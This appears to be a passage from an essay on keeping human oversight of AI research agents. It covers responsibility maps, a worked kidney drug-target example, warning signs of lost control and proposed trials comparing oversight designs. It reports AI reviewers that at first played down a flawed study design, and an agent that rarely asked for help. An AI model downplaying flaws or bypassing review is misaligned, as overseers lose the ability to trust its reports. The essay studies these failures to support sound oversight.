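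The right level also depends on the field. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) attributes this partly to differences in how quickly and cheaply experiments give feedback and whether people can observe the intermediate steps. The right level can also depend on who owns the equipment. According to *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), full autonomy is a reasonable aspiration for a chemistry laboratory with its own instruments, but an unacceptable risk at a national facility that many groups share. *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends granting no more autonomy than the weakest safeguard can support. For instance, a complete log doesn't help an overseer who knows too little to tell whether the agent is right.

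Human oversight takes time, which Zenil and colleagues try to capture in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*. They write the time a combined team needs as

Tₕ₊ₘ = Tₕ + Tₘ + C

where Tₕ is human time, Tₘ is machine time and C is the time spent on coordination. They ask when a team would be faster than either people or machines alone. If Tₕ and Tₘ are the times each would need for the whole job, the answer is never, because the sum of positive times is larger than any one of them. The formula makes more sense if each covers only a share of the work. Every additional approval then adds to C, and Zenil and colleagues expect C to be largest in fields such as medicine and social science, where results need a lot of interpretation.

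King also wants institutions to draw up a responsibility map before they use an autonomous system. The map names who authorises each type of experiment, who monitors it, who stops the system if necessary, who checks the conclusions, and who investigates and reports failures. It also states who is legally and ethically accountable. As Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, the map should distinguish doing a task from having authority over it. For example, a critic agent may find a flaw but have no power to stop the project. An agent with no formal authority can also steer a decision by controlling which hypotheses a scientist sees.

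King disagrees with Heidari and Mohseni about who should have the last word on a result. King would give the most weight to whichever person, AI or combination has proved most reliable at the task, and thinks scientists shouldn't overrule a well-validated machine conclusion on intuition. Heidari and Mohseni leave the final interpretation to a person even if the AI is better at it. King cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person often made the results worse.

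This supports King if the aim is to be right as often as possible. But a group that always defers to the more reliable party may end up with correct results it can't explain, which Heidari and Mohseni want to avoid. King shares some of their concern. He leaves the choice of research objectives to people, and wants AI systems to explain discoveries in ways that measurably improve what scientists can do. His test is whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems they couldn't before. A group could use the same test to find out whether it understands a finding. A group that doesn't understand a well-tested conclusion can still act on it and label it as verified but not understood. The remaining disagreement is about conclusions that nobody can test well, where neither the AI nor the scientist has much of a track record.

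### A worked example: searching for a drug target

Suppose a university group wants to find a protein that a drug could block to slow scarring in diseased kidneys. The group has a leader, a cell biologist, a statistician and a doctoral student. They use an AI agent that reads papers, proposes targets and analyses data. They also have gene-activity measurements from patients at two hospitals and kidney cells from six donors.

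The leader chooses the problem after patients and doctors rank it above two others the group could study. The group then agrees what would count against a target. If blocking the protein doesn't reduce collagen, a main component of scar tissue, by at least 15%, they will drop it. They also draw up a responsibility map:

| Action | What the agent does | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
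| Choose targets | Proposes candidates with evidence for and against | Biologist | Leader |
| Plan the analysis | Suggests methods and criticises the plan | Statistician | Leader |
| Analyse hospital data | Writes the code, then runs the approved version | Statistician | Student, with a separate analysis |
| Test targets in cells | Suggests doses | Biologist | Student, who repeats one test |
| Interpret results | Offers alternatives after people write theirs | Biologist | Whole group |
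| Suspend the agent | Reports errors | Anyone in the group | Leader, who investigates |
| Submit the paper | Checks numbers and references | Leader | Two colleagues from other groups |

Each member writes down a few targets before anyone sees the agent's suggestions. The agent proposes 40. The biologist receives them in random order, without the agent's ranking, and spends two days on the evidence. She picks three to test: the agent's first choice, its 23rd choice, and one from the group's own list that the agent missed. She picks the 23rd because people born without a working copy of its gene are healthy, which suggests that blocking the protein would be safe. She rejects the agent's second choice because it is a protein the heart needs.

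The group delegates the literature search, most of the programming, the statistical runs and the figures to an AI agent. The statistician fixes the analysis plan before the agent sees which samples came from scarred kidneys, and reads the code before the agent runs it. After that, the agent can run the code but not change it.

People check by hand the steps that most of the conclusions depend on. The statistician compares 100 sample labels with the hospital records. The biologist reads the 12 core papers in full. The group knows 150 papers mainly from the agent's summaries and lists these as skimmed references.

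The student works on one target without AI, from the raw data to a conclusion, and also measures collagen by hand. Her analysis includes 112 patients, but the agent's includes 118. It takes her a day to find that the agent counted six patients twice because they attended both hospitals. The exercise trains the student and gives the group an independent check, since a second agent might have made the same mistake.

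In the cell experiments, blocking the 23rd-ranked protein lowers collagen by 30%. The agent concludes in its draft that the protein drives scarring. The biologist has already written down another possible explanation, which is that the treatment slows cell growth and fewer cells make less collagen. She counts the cells and finds 15% fewer in the treated dishes. Collagen per cell is therefore 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%, of the level in untreated dishes. This 18% fall still passes the group's threshold but is much less impressive than 30%. The group reports both figures in the paper.

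The decision record includes the reasons for choosing and rejecting targets, the double-counted patients, the new interpretation, and who approved each change. People write the entries as they work. In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), astronomers describe approving milestones before agents started work and asking to see the code run in notebooks. But their account relies on a summary that the coordinating agent prepared afterwards, which is weaker evidence of what people decided than entries they wrote at the time.

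Two weeks before submission, two colleagues from other groups question the authors for an hour and a half, with no AI in the room. They ask why the group measured collagen as it did, which result would have made it drop the target, and what the weakest core paper shows. The statistician redoes the main comparison from the raw data while the colleagues watch. Heidari and Mohseni rely on talks, examinations and replies to reviewers for this kind of questioning, but holding it before submission leaves time to act on the answers. If nobody could explain a method, the group would replace it or postpone the paper until somebody could. The authors can't explain why cells from two of the six donors didn't respond, and they say this in the paper.

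### Signs that people are losing control

It is fairly easy to spot when a leader has approved work without having time to read it. If the leader approves a 60-page analysis four minutes after it arrives, nobody has reviewed it. The group can also work out beforehand how much the leader can review. A leader who has six hours a week for reviewing and needs three hours for each analysis can supervise two a week. If the agent produces ten a week, the group should run it less often. Few projects measure how much time people spend on this work. The particle-physics project didn't record people's working time in a form suitable for measuring productivity, though its report proposes that future studies do so.

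A group may not notice that nobody can explain a method until a colleague asks about it. Typical signs are that people say the agent chose the method, ask the agent for the answer, or refer every question to one person who has left. The leader can test for this in ordinary meetings by asking someone who didn't run the analysis to explain the method.

A group that accepts every AI proposal may not be checking them carefully, though the proposals may all be good. If a fifth of proposals are flawed, roughly the error rate in Kosmos's reports, the chance that twenty in a row are sound is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. After twenty acceptances in a row, the leader could slip in a proposal with a known flaw and see whether anyone objects. Rejections need reasons too, since people also turn down good advice.

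A group also can't assume that an agent will ask for help when it needs it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions, and encouraged it to seek feedback. It asked one question across all ten tasks. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The only reply it got to any question was an automatic message to continue, so the lower score doesn't show that help from a person would do harm.

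The most worrying sign is that only outsiders find a group's serious errors, as happened with the A-Lab's supposedly new compounds. A group can keep a list of its errors, with who found each one and when. If referees and readers find most of the serious ones, the internal checks aren't working. A short list may mean that the group isn't looking for errors. To make outside checks easier, Leonel da Silva and colleagues want teams to register high-stakes AI discovery projects in advance, including the model's design, its training data and how they will validate the results.

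### The urgent-need exception

Suppose the group were looking for a drug against a new virus that was killing thousands of people a week. Heidari and Mohseni's exception for urgent research would let it delegate the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, while people still chose the goals. The exception has four conditions: exceptional stakes, democratic approval by the people affected or their representatives, disclosure, and priority for the results in later research.

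A funding deadline or a competitor doesn't entitle a group to this exception. The democratic condition would also be hard to meet in an emergency unless a government or funder had agreed on a procedure beforehand. But many urgent projects don't need the exception, since doctors can use a drug that has passed its trials even if no one yet understands how it works. The exception matters only when taking time to understand would delay the research itself. In the kidney project, the hand checks, the student's analysis and the questioning might add a month, but years of drug development would follow, so skipping them would save very little time.

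### Has anyone tested these designs?

Most of these designs are untested. The evidence for them is mainly arguments, studies of other tasks, and researchers' reports on a single project of their own.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing such a division of work. It compared two ways of using AI agents for social-science research on four real datasets. In the controlled design, the AI did the reasoning, but fixed code prepared the data and estimated the results. A person had to approve the research question and the strategy for establishing cause and effect before seeing the results, and then had to approve publication. In the uncontrolled design, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote its own analysis code and continued without approval. Three experts found critical failures in 72 of the 100 uncontrolled runs and 16 of the 100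 controlled ones. The gap was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, the dataset that appeared least often in published research.

In one controlled run, the system tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. It compared rural people with city dwellers, but the two groups were already on different trends before the scheme began. The AI reviewers reported the problem but at first played it down. The person doing the final review refused to approve the paper.

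Zhu and colleagues then ran 80 more trials to separate the effects of human approval and fixed code, with 20 runs for each combination:

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 failures | 7 failures |
| AI-written code | 9 failures | 14 failures |

Both features seem to help, but the numbers are too small to show which helps more. With fixed code, the difference between having and not having human approval could easily be due to chance.

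The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also favours human approval. If a person refused to publish a flawed study, that run counted as a success. This is a fair measure of control, but a group that refused everything would get a perfect score without publishing any findings. In the controlled design, 35 of the 100 runs failed the experts' standard for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs therefore didn't count as failures, presumably because a person refused to publish them. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long people spent on each approval, whether they could explain the results, or whether they kept their skills.

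### A trial that would compare them

A better trial would give small research projects to teams of scientists and randomly assign each team to one of three designs. In the first, a person's only role is to approve the finished paper. In the second, people keep the roles that Heidari and Mohseni give them. In the third, as King proposes, the person or the AI has authority over each task, depending on which has the better record at it. All teams would have the same model, budget and working hours, so that no design could do better just because its teams worked longer.

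The organisers would choose questions whose answers they knew but hadn't published, and plant errors in some of the data. They would count each team's correct findings as well as its mistakes, so that no team could win by refusing to publish, and record how many planted errors it caught before submission. Examiners who didn't know the team's design would question its members, who couldn't use AI, and give them a related problem to solve. A year later, the members would repeat a skills test they had taken at the start.

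The trial would need roughly 80 projects for each design, or 240 in all, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 40% to 20%. It would need more if each team did several projects, because results from the same team tend to be similar. Some projects should also go to people alone and to agents alone, to show whether working together helps.

Full comparisons would be expensive. Emami and colleagues suggest starting with surveys, agents' logs and tests of single steps, and running full comparisons only where the early signs are strong. A graduate school could begin with one year's students and one decision, such as choosing among an agent's hypotheses with or without seeing its ranking.

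The full trial could do a lot to settle King's disagreement with Heidari and Mohseni. If King's teams produced more correct findings and did just as well in the examinations and skills tests, Heidari and Mohseni's stricter rules would be hard to justify on practical grounds. If King's teams were right more often but couldn't explain their results, each field would have to decide how many correct findings to give up for understanding.
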